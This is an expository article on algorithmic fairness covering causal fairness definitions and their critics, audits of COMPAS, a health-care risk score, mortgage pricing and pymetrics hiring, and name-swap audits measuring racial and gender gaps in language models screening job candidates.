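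Someone has to decide which paths in the graph are fair, because the graph does not determine this. Kusner and colleagues accept the path through department choice at Berkeley because they consider the choice to be under the applicant's control. Someone who thinks that schools steered girls away from mathematics might reject that path. *Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021) gives expected salary as an example of an "admissible" attribute, though a person's expectations could reflect past pay discrimination.

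*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) studies models that score résumés. Drawing on American disparate impact law, it divides the indirect influence of race or sex into a "business necessity" path, through education and work experience, and a "redlining" path, through name and state of residence. Real résumé datasets rarely record race or sex, and experiments that swap names can disturb the normal relationship between names and other facts about applicants.

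Yu and colleagues generated 60,800 artificial résumés for five occupations. They took combinations of sex, race, age, state and education among employed people aged 18 to 44 from a national survey, and estimates of work experience from a household survey. They assigned first names based on sex and age, and surnames based on race. Four language models and four models that also read images then scored the résumés against job descriptions.

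To separate the two paths, let s(q, r) be the average score if qualifications were typical of group q, while names and addresses were typical of group r. The effects of moving from group A to group B are

qualifications effect = ½[s(B,B) − s(A,B)] + ½[s(B,A) − s(A,A)]

proxy effect = ½[s(B,B) − s(B,A)] + ½[s(A,B) − s(A,A)]

Each formula averages over both orders of making the changes, because qualifications and proxies can influence each other. Suppose s(A,A) and s(B,B) are both 70, s(B,A) is 76 and s(A,B) is 66. Then the qualifications effect is +5 and the proxy effect is −5. Average scores are equal only because the better qualifications of B's members offset the penalty on their names and addresses. Yu and colleagues report five patterns of discrimination that overall measures did not capture.

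The division has a weaker legal basis than its labels suggest. Yu and colleagues assume that education is job-related, whereas the employer in *Griggs* lost because it had not shown that its diploma requirement was. They acknowledge that other divisions are plausible. The names they use are also unusually clean signals of race. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that real names convey education, income and citizenship as well.

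### What causal fairness can cost

Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that policies satisfying counterfactual or path-specific fairness are almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that another available policy would be better according to every decision-maker in a certain class. They illustrated this with 100,000 simulated college applicants. For each causal definition they tried, the college could have had both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group by dropping the definition.

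The theorem assumes that the college has a limited number of places and that the decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank them within each group, disagreeing only about how much weight to give diversity. "Almost always" refers to the possible distributions of applicants, excluding some in which many applicants are equally valuable to the college. The result also covers causal versions of equalised odds, but it does not always hold for a causal version of predictive parity.

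The class of decision-makers does not include everyone with a stake in the decision. An applicant who loses a place under the better policy might object, and so might someone who thinks it wrong for race to influence admissions whatever the results. The theorem shows what is lost by following that principle, but doesn't refute it. The policies that are not dominated also generally set a separate threshold for each group, which is legally risky in the United States.

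In the college example, counterfactual fairness requires a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance. The bank example helps explain why. Suppose the bank sets one approval rate for each combination of group and neighbourhood. Under the earlier assumption about U, a quarter of A's northerners would have lived in the north as members of B, and the rest in the south. Their approval rate must therefore equal a weighted average of B's two rates. If A's northerners have the highest rate, both of B's rates must be just as high, or the average would be lower. B's southerners would have been spread across both neighbourhoods as members of A, so by the same argument A's southerners must have that rate too. Whichever combination has the highest rate, all four rates must be equal.

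In World 2, this lottery would reduce the bank's profit from 150 units to zero, compared with 61 under equalised odds. A college can avoid the lottery if changing group would shift everyone's test score by the same amount, because it can then satisfy the definition by setting group thresholds that differ by that amount. The attendance example has such a uniform shift, so its last formula can still rank applicants. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect these shifts to be rare in practice.

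### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

That last formula gives every applicant a score of 90 + U₂. If U₂ has the same distribution in both groups, any threshold selects the same share of each. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) prove more generally that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the background factors are independent of group. They also argue that anyone can turn a predictor with demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one.

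In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition, accepts the first claim for the special case in which predictions depend only on such background factors. The claim doesn't hold for every causal graph or extend to path-specific versions of the definition. Silva rejects the second claim with a counterexample in which each person's score is the number of standard deviations by which they exceed their own group's average. If the scores are normally distributed, they have the same distribution in every group, so demographic parity holds.

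Suppose someone in group A scores one standard deviation above average, and let ρ be the correlation between people's scores as members of A and their scores as members of B. As a member of B, this person would be expected to score ρ standard deviations above average. If ρ is 1, the score stays the same, but if ρ is 0, the expected score is average. The score is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1. No experiment can measure ρ, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups.

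Rosenblatt and Witter avoid this problem by choosing the causal model themselves. They define the background factor as the prediction, so changing a person's group does not change the prediction. In the version where the bank approves all of B's northerners and a random quarter of A's northerners, it approves 20% of each group. Under the earlier model of where people live, an approved member of B would have had only a 25% chance of approval as a member of A. Under Rosenblatt and Witter's model, the same person's background factor is "approved", so they would be approved in either group.

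Silva objects that such a factor is a mathematical construct and that there is no reason to think it causes anything. Rosenblatt and Witter themselves acknowledge that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once a causal model is specified. Silva's position is more convincing for testing real decisions, because if an analyst could invent a causal model to suit the decision, every decision with equal selection rates would pass. But Silva's counterexample also exposes a weakness in counterfactual fairness, since the result can depend on a number nobody can measure.

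### Can race or sex change on its own?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a more basic objection, arguing that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. A causal graph with an arrow from sex to department choice instead treats sex as a trait separate from its effects. It also assumes modularity, meaning that one arrow could change while the others stayed the same. On their view, expectations about which subjects suit women were part of what it meant to be a woman applying to Berkeley. Comparing a woman with a man who has the same department preferences therefore changes one part of that status while holding another fixed, so it does not isolate sex.

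If an analyst changes a person's race but holds neighbourhood, schooling and income constant, little more than ancestry and appearance may be left to change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that discrimination is wrong because of what such traits mean socially, so a model that removes this meaning leaves out what makes discrimination wrong. They suggest diagrams of the practices and beliefs that make up a group, which people could use to debate which practices are fair.

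Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all together. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, because the justification for calling outcomes unfair rests on plausible causal chains from race to those outcomes. Silva dismisses the argument that race has too many aspects for any of them to count as a cause, calling it an "old favorite zombie."

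Nilforoshan and colleagues describe another reply, which is to change only the race that a decision-maker perceives, for example by changing the name on a job application. Researchers can make this change, but a name also conveys information other than race, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend their objection to most interpretations of such experiments. A classifier may also infer race from hundreds of features, so changing the name alone may leave most of the information about race in place.

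These replies support counterfactuals about particular aspects of race, such as a name or access to good schools, but they do not give a single meaning to "if this applicant had been white". Somebody still has to choose which aspects to change, much as somebody has to choose which paths are fair.

### How close this comes to "because of"

Counterfactual tests resemble the legal idea of acting because of a protected attribute, and Nilforoshan and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness as a way of codifying disparate treatment. But the veterans' preference that the Supreme Court upheld in *Feeney* would fail counterfactual fairness. If sex and everything it affects had been different, many of the women who lost out would probably have been veterans and ranked higher.

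The direct effect fits that case better. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, proposed treating the direct effect of sex as intentional discrimination. In *Feeney* it was zero, since the state treated male and female non-veterans alike. But the direct effect of race is also zero when a lender adds census tract to a model to exclude Black borrowers, because the model still treats Black and white applicants from the same tract alike. The intent test prohibits such masking. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that Pearl's formula is at best an incomplete account of Title VII, under which a claimant can win by showing that sex was "a motivating factor" even if other factors also motivated the decision.

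Both tests change something about the applicant, whereas *Feeney* concerns why officials chose a rule. A counterfactual question closer to *Feeney* would be whether the Massachusetts legislature would have adopted the preference if most veterans had been women. For a classifier, it would be whether the developer would have kept census tract as a feature if it had mainly screened out white borrowers. A causal graph of the applicants cannot show this, because it leaves out the people who built the model.

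## What records of deployed systems show

A researcher needs records of the people a real system scored, and usually of what happened to them later, to check it against any of these measures. Companies rarely release these records. The main studies exist because a newsroom used Florida's open-records law, a hospital gave researchers access to its files, lenders must report data on mortgages, and one hiring company agreed to share its results.

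### COMPAS

Courts in Broward County, Florida, have used COMPAS, a commercial risk score from 1 to 10, mainly to help decide which defendants to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It takes each person's race from the sheriff's records. These are the numbers for Black and white defendants:

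| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 5 or more, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Score of 5 or more, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Score below 5, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Score below 5, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they reoffended. Among those who did not, 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) scored 5 or more on COMPAS, compared with 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who did, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants scored below 5. COMPAS therefore failed equalised odds, because both its false positive and false negative rates differed by race.

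Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, grouped people by their scores instead. Among defendants who scored 5 or more, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. The four-point gap is just short of statistical significance in samples of this size, so a judge could interpret a high score in much the same way for either group. Northpointe's researchers called this predictive parity and said it showed the score was not biased. ProPublica replied that the score looks very different to defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

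Both sides' calculations were correct. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova's identity implies that, with these rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants even if COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for both groups. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.91, mainly because COMPAS gave high scores to 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended but only 52% of the white defendants who did.

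Among people scored too late for a full two-year follow-up, ProPublica mistakenly kept those who had reoffended and dropped those who had not. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected this, which lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also lowers the predictive values, because fewer of the people with high scores count as reoffenders, so the figures of 63% and 59% are too high. It hardly affects the false positive rate, which concerns only people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

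Northpointe's defence also does not extend to sex, because COMPAS failed predictive parity between women and men. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with scores of 8 to 10 reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The deeper dispute is over the use of arrests as the target. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) repeats the objection that arrests are a distorted measure of crime. Even a small bias in arrests could reverse Northpointe's comparison. Nobody knows how many of the 1,369 Black defendants in the first row of the table would have avoided arrest if police had treated them as they treat white people. If one in ten would have, the predictive value for Black defendants would fall from 63% to 57%, below the figure for white defendants.

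Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also fitted their own models to ProPublica's data. They report that common models make the racial bias in the data worse, and that fairness constraints need not reduce accuracy in predicting the crimes that courts care about. They describe the data as COMPAS's training set, but ProPublica collected scores that COMPAS had already produced and the arrests that followed. Their results therefore concern models that someone might build from those records, and are weaker evidence about how COMPAS produced its scores.

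### A health care score with the wrong target

Many American health systems use a commercial score to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 as white. They also had the score's inputs, its target and data on the patients' later health, which outsiders almost never get.

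The score used one year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's medical costs in the next year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered enrolling the others above the 55th. The score was well calibrated for costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

But the programme was for people with complex health needs, and Black and white patients with equal costs did not have equal needs. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score. They cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of costs underestimated how sick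 Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the lower costs, including difficulty travelling to appointments, less trust in doctors, and discrimination by doctors.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to measure the effect on the programme. They swapped a white patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

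A hospital could not achieve that result just by choosing a better target, because the simulation used information about patients' health that becomes available only after the prediction. In a more realistic experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was less useful for controlling spending, since the patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

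Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify, but an auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the score disadvantaged white patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so the score selected them at a higher rate. The selection rate for white patients was about 63% of the rate for Black patients, below the rule's 80% threshold.

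Doctors made the final decisions but corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those the new model predicted to be sickest would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions. Bias was measured as the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score. The new target reduced it by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, or 86% according to Chicago Booth. In 2024 the US health department extended its rules against discrimination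 to software that supports decisions about patients, a change Swisher presents as a response to the problem.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original study covered one score at one medical centre. The manufacturer's own check reduces this concern for that score but provides no evidence about competing products. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine how a biased target makes it harder to choose features. For example, how often someone has seen a specialist may improve predictions of spending but worsen predictions of need, because it partly reflects access to care.

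### Mortgage prices and approvals

Lenders can often explain a higher interest rate by pointing to a higher risk of default. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found a group of loans for which that explanation is weak. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the US government sponsors, guarantee many mortgages. They charge the lender a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. In return they take on the credit risk, as NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* explains. If two borrowers fall in the same cell of the fee table, the lender has no obvious reason based on default risk to charge them different rates. In simplified form, the comparison is

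interest rate = β × minority + γ(cell) + ε

Here "minority" is 1 for a Black or Latino borrower and 0 otherwise, γ is the usual rate for that cell, and β is the extra rate that minority borrowers pay. The test is a version of conditional demographic parity that compares prices instead of approvals and uses the factors in the fee table as the legitimate ones.

Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more interest and estimated the total cost at over $450 million a year. In a 2019 version of the study, the estimated gap was 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for loans to buy a home, or about $158 in the first year on a $200,000 loan. Online lenders that rely on algorithms had similar gaps on these guaranteed loans but smaller gaps on some federally insured loans. In the 2019 version, they also estimated that discrimination had led lenders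 to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but they found no discrimination in approvals by the online lenders.

A mortgage's price includes more than its interest rate, and borrowers can pay an upfront charge, called "discount points", to get a lower rate. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2021) used data on rates, points and fees. It found that minority borrowers had higher rates, but differences in points offset the higher rates, and total fees did not differ. Suppose a lender offers everyone a choice between 6.5% with no points and 6.25% with an upfront payment. If minority borrowers choose the first option more often, perhaps because they have less cash, their average rate will be higher even though the lender offers everyone the same terms.

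This is a serious challenge to reading a rate gap as discrimination, but it does not quite settle the question. Records of the loans people took do not show how a loan officer or website presented the options. A lender could offer everyone identical terms and still steer some customers towards the option with a higher rate.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential application data that included the recommendations of automated underwriting systems. These systems do not receive applicants' race, but they approve minority applicants less often because those applicants tend to have lower credit scores and more debt. Recorded risk factors explained most of the racial gap in lenders' denials, leaving a gap of one to two percentage points. Risk factors that the systems used but the researchers could not see explained at least part of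 the rest.

The finding is good evidence that lenders now seldom treat similar applicants very differently. It is weaker evidence about proxies, because controlling for the underwriting system's recommendation hides the effect of any features that stand in for race, as controlling for neighbourhood does in World 1.

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examined whether more powerful models would rely on such proxies. They predicted default on US mortgages with traditional models and with machine learning, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. A new model can redistribute credit in two ways. It may capture more flexible relationships, such as low income mattering more when the loan is large, or it may combine features to reconstruct race, which they call triangulation.

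To separate the two, Fuster and colleagues compared the gain from a more flexible model with the gain from adding race as an input. If the new model's advantage came from reconstructing race, an old model given race should capture much of it. They attributed the wider disparities in interest rates mainly to flexibility. In the loan example's terms, their mortgage data resembled World 2 more than World 1, so removing every trace of race from the features would have left most of the new disparity in place. Their predictions used real loans, but the interest rates came from a model of the market, so the study forecasts an effect rather than recording what a particular lender did.

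### Screening job applicants

Amazon built a recruiting tool that learned from ten years of mostly male résumés. According to a 2018 Reuters investigation, the tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a club. Amazon's engineers made it neutral to those words but could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways, and the company abandoned the project. There are no public figures on the tool's selection rates.

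A much larger set of records comes from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants using online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics' database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored 0.5 or more, and employers were likely to reject the others without further review.

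Across all positions, the classifiers recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest selection ratio was 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company's own researchers had reported a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, because US guidelines apply the rule to individual jobs. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the selection ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They included only positions where enough applicants had stated their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 136 met both conditions. With hundreds of tests, some results would be significant by chance, and after a correction for this, 82 positions remained, or 10.6%. These positions received 26% of all applications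 from Black applicants. The corresponding figures for Asian applicants were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications.

An overall average can hide such gaps because they partly cancel out. Suppose an employer accepts 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants for one job, and 40% and 80% for another. If each group splits its applications evenly between the two jobs, both groups have an overall acceptance rate of 60%, but the rates for each job fail the rule.

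The games contained no obvious information about race, and pymetrics tried to remove disparities from every model it built. The result therefore shows that neutral inputs and an effort to avoid disparities do not guarantee equal selection rates. The games may have acted as a proxy for race, but a classifier that looks for people like the current staff may also reproduce whatever shaped the employer's earlier hiring. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they could not tell which explanation was right, or whether another model would have served the employers equally well with a smaller disparity.

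Most applicants did not state their race, or belonged to none of the four groups in the analysis. Bommasani and colleagues think this led them to underestimate the total, partly because they excluded positions where too few applicants had given their race. People who answer such a question may also differ from those who don't, which could raise or lower the selection rates.

The records also show that 10% of people who applied to four positions received no recommendation for any of them. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the share would have been about 3%. Employers used the same game results for nearly a year, so an applicant who played in an unusual way could be rejected by one after another. If this harm were equally common in two groups, comparing them would not detect it, and the system could still satisfy demographic parity.

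### Which measures the systems pass

Each of these systems passes, or comes close to passing, at least one test that someone has proposed as a standard of fairness:

| System | Passes or nearly passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Predictive parity by race | Equalised odds by race; predictive parity by sex |
| Health care score | Calibration for cost | Calibration for health |
| Mortgage prices | Conditional demographic parity, counting rates, points and fees | The same measure, counting interest rates alone |
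| Mortgage approvals | Conditional demographic parity, given recorded risk | Demographic parity |
| pymetrics | Four-fifths rule across all positions | Four-fifths rule at 10.6% of positions tested for Black applicants |

Only the conflict over COMPAS results by race comes from the incompatibility theorems. The health care score gives two results because it has two possible targets, and the pymetrics figures differ because one analysis pools jobs that the other keeps separate. So besides choosing a fairness measure, an auditor has to decide what outcome to measure, what counts as the price, and which decisions to group together.

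### Outcomes that nobody observes

Checking equalised odds requires knowing what would have happened to the people a classifier turned down. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer never learns how well a rejected candidate would have worked. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases get a label, meaning a recorded outcome.

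In World 2 of the loan example, the bank approves 100 members of group B, of whom 86 repay, and rejects 400. The true positive rate could be anywhere from 18% (86/486), if all 400 would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. For group A, the range is from 77% (344/444) to 100%. The bank therefore cannot show from its own records whether it satisfies equal opportunity. It can easily check predictive parity, which concerns only the people it approved. A company asked to defend its classifier may find predictive parity attractive for that reason alone.

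Missing outcomes can also distort what a model learns in training. Suppose a loan officer approved a few southerners after meeting them and judging them unusually reliable, and 90% of them repaid. Because the records don't include what the officer learned in those meetings, a model trained on these loans would give every southerner a score of 0.90, although only 74% of southerners would repay. If the officer had demanded more of members of B than of A, the model would overestimate how likely members of B are to repay.

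The problem affects the studies to different degrees. Obermeyer and colleagues could observe patients' health whether or not they joined the programme. ProPublica could follow only defendants who spent time out of jail, and judges had seen the COMPAS scores when they decided whom to release. A lender can reduce the problem by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, but this leads to some extra defaults. Courts can hardly release dangerous defendants at random, so researchers who study courts usually compare strict and lenient judges who hear similar cases.

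### Guessing race from a name and address

Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, reviewed 15 US enforcement actions and listed missing data on protected groups among five obstacles that research could help with. A common way to estimate race from surnames and addresses is a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has a given surname, taken from the census, and updates it using the person's address:

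P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 40% of people with a person's surname are Black and 60% are white. If a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the person's census tract, the method puts the odds that the person is Black at 40 × 3 to 60, or 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance. It assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each race.

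Black and white Americans share many surnames, so the estimate of their race depends heavily on address. The method often misclassifies Black people in mostly white areas as white. If they are better off than other Black people, the people it identifies as Black will be poorer on average than Black people as a whole, and it will exaggerate a disparity in lending.

The way an auditor uses the probabilities matters too. Suppose an auditor of the loan example does not know anyone's group but knows that the north is 80% A and the south 80% B. One option is to assign each person to the likelier group. Another is to count each northerner as 0.8 of a member of A and 0.2 of a member of B, and the reverse for southerners. The table gives the gap in approval rates that the auditor would report, in percentage points:

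| The bank's rule | True gap | Likelier group | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the north | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Approve all of A and none of B | 100 | 60 | 36 |

Assigning people to their more likely group overstates the gap for the first bank, because it treats everyone in the north as a member of A. Weighting gives the right figure for that bank, which decides by neighbourhood regardless of group. But weighting badly understates the gap for the second bank, which treats neighbours differently according to their group. It can miss most of the disparity when a lender discriminates directly in this way.

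### Causes and motives

Even complete and accurate records of race and outcomes don't establish what caused a disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the disparity they found to the score's target because they had the score's inputs and target, and could train new models that differed only in what they predicted. ProPublica had only the scores and later arrests. In its regression, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending. That result could reflect questions that act as proxies for race, or real differences in risk that the regression did not include.

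The records contain even less about motive. Predicting costs was standard practice in the health care industry, and non-profit hospitals and public agencies used similar scores, so the choice of target is poor evidence that anyone wanted to exclude Black patients. The manufacturer's response after it learned of the problem also suggests that it had no such aim. But those facts come from the product's history and the company's conduct, not from the hospital's files. As with masking, the files would look the same if the manufacturer had chosen this target to exclude Black patients.

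## What controlled experiments on models show

Controlled experiments can isolate causes that records of real decisions leave uncertain. In a paired-input audit, a researcher submits two versions of a case that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name on a résumé. If the decisions differ systematically, the signal caused the difference.

Economists developed the method to study employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. About 9.7% of résumés with White-coded names (those much more common among white Americans) led to a callback, compared with 6.5% of those with Black-coded names, a selection ratio of 0.67. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US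 companies. Keita and colleagues report that White-coded names had an advantage of 2.1 percentage points in that study. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan put it at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

A language model acts as a classifier when a prompt asks it to read an application and answer yes or no. Auditing a model is much cheaper than auditing employers, and researchers have now tested dozens of models.

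### Swapping the name

Gao and colleagues created 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 real entry-level job postings and submitted them to 14 models. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a Black-coded name and the other a White-coded name. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

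Only the pairs with two different answers affect the result. If b pairs have a "yes" for the White-coded name alone and c pairs have one for the Black-coded name alone, out of N pairs, then

gap = (b − c) / N

For GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, this is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names. McNemar's test shows whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. Its statistic, (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), is 186 here, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. These are the results for five of the models:

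| Model | Release | "Yes" only for White-coded name | "Yes" only for Black-coded name | Gap in points (+ favours White-coded names) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

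None of the 13 models released since the start of 2024 significantly favoured White-coded names. Nine favoured Black-coded names, or seven after correcting for the number of models. The pattern for gender was similar, with GPT-3.5 favouring men by 1.92 points and ten of the 12 later models tested favouring women, by up to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. This is plausible, but they did not vary the training, and only one of their models predates 2024.

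Most of these gaps are too small to matter under the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5 returned a yes for about 90% of Black-coded candidates and 92% of White-coded ones, a ratio of 0.98. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which returned a yes only about a quarter of the time, so its gap of 5.80 points in favour of women puts the ratio of men's rate to women's at roughly 0.8, close to the rule's threshold.

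An average gap near zero can hide many individual changes. With GPT-oss-120b, swapping the name changed the answer in 2,803 pairs, or 12% of the total, but the changes went almost equally in both directions. Some of these changes may be noise, since a model can answer the same question differently even at its least random setting. The rest would be failures of counterfactual fairness.

Differences in how a model treats two groups can also cancel out across qualifications, leaving the average scores equal. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of invented freelancers and projects. Names suggesting different genders or ethnic origins had little effect on the average score, but the model gave the same qualifications different weights for different groups. Suppose a model adds a point for a master's degree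 if the name suggests group A, but adds half a point for every candidate from group B. If half of each group has a master's, both groups gain half a point on average, but candidates with a master's gain half a point less in group B than in group A.

The main weakness of a name swap is that it can only detect responses to the name. The bank that approves everyone in the north of the city would pass, despite its unequal approval rates, because its model never receives a name.

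### Changing the question and the surrounding text

Keita and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion about gender. They took 2,484 public résumés and made twelve versions of each, a male and a female one for each of six racial or ethnic groups. Qualifications and experience stayed the same, but the versions differed in name, title and pronouns, in a clause about affiliations and languages, and in gender-typed wording, such as "empathetic" for a woman and "decisive" for a man. Five models then estimated a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715. Differences by race varied much more from model to model.

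GPT-4o-mini took part in both audits. Gao and colleagues found that it called back women 1.85 points more often than men, while Keita and colleagues found that, as an ordinary recruiter, it estimated salaries $899 higher for the male versions. The audits asked for different outputs, but they also used different cues. To separate the cues, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and combined each name line (name, title and pronouns) with each kind of wording. The table shows how much each change raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate, as a percentage of the average for the original female versions:

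| Model | Male name line | Male-typed wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

The contradiction over GPT-4o-mini may come from the wording, since the name line had no detectable effect on its estimates. Both the wording and the name line affected the other three models' estimates. When the models acted as senior experts, the name line had a detectable effect only on Llama's estimates, but male-typed wording raised the estimates of every model.

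It is hard to say whether the effect of wording is unfair. Some of the phrases, such as "technical lead" and "people manager", could describe different kinds of experience. But writers of recommendation letters tend to describe women in warmer terms and men in more forceful ones. If they do this even when the women and men are equally able, a model that rewards forceful terms will disadvantage women even after an employer removes applicants' names.

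Information about the employer can also affect how a model treats candidates. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models a simple screening task with an instruction not to discriminate, and found racial gaps of no more than about 2 points. They then added the name and location of a real company and a description of its culture. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points, and the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were between 6 and 9. The gaps reached 12 points across all their experiments and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

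Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps were similar after they deleted it. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason in writing before answering, but returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gao and colleagues also named a real employer and location in each prompt, without any warning about discrimination, and found racial gaps of at most about 3 points. Company details therefore don't always produce a large gap, and nobody has explained which combinations do.

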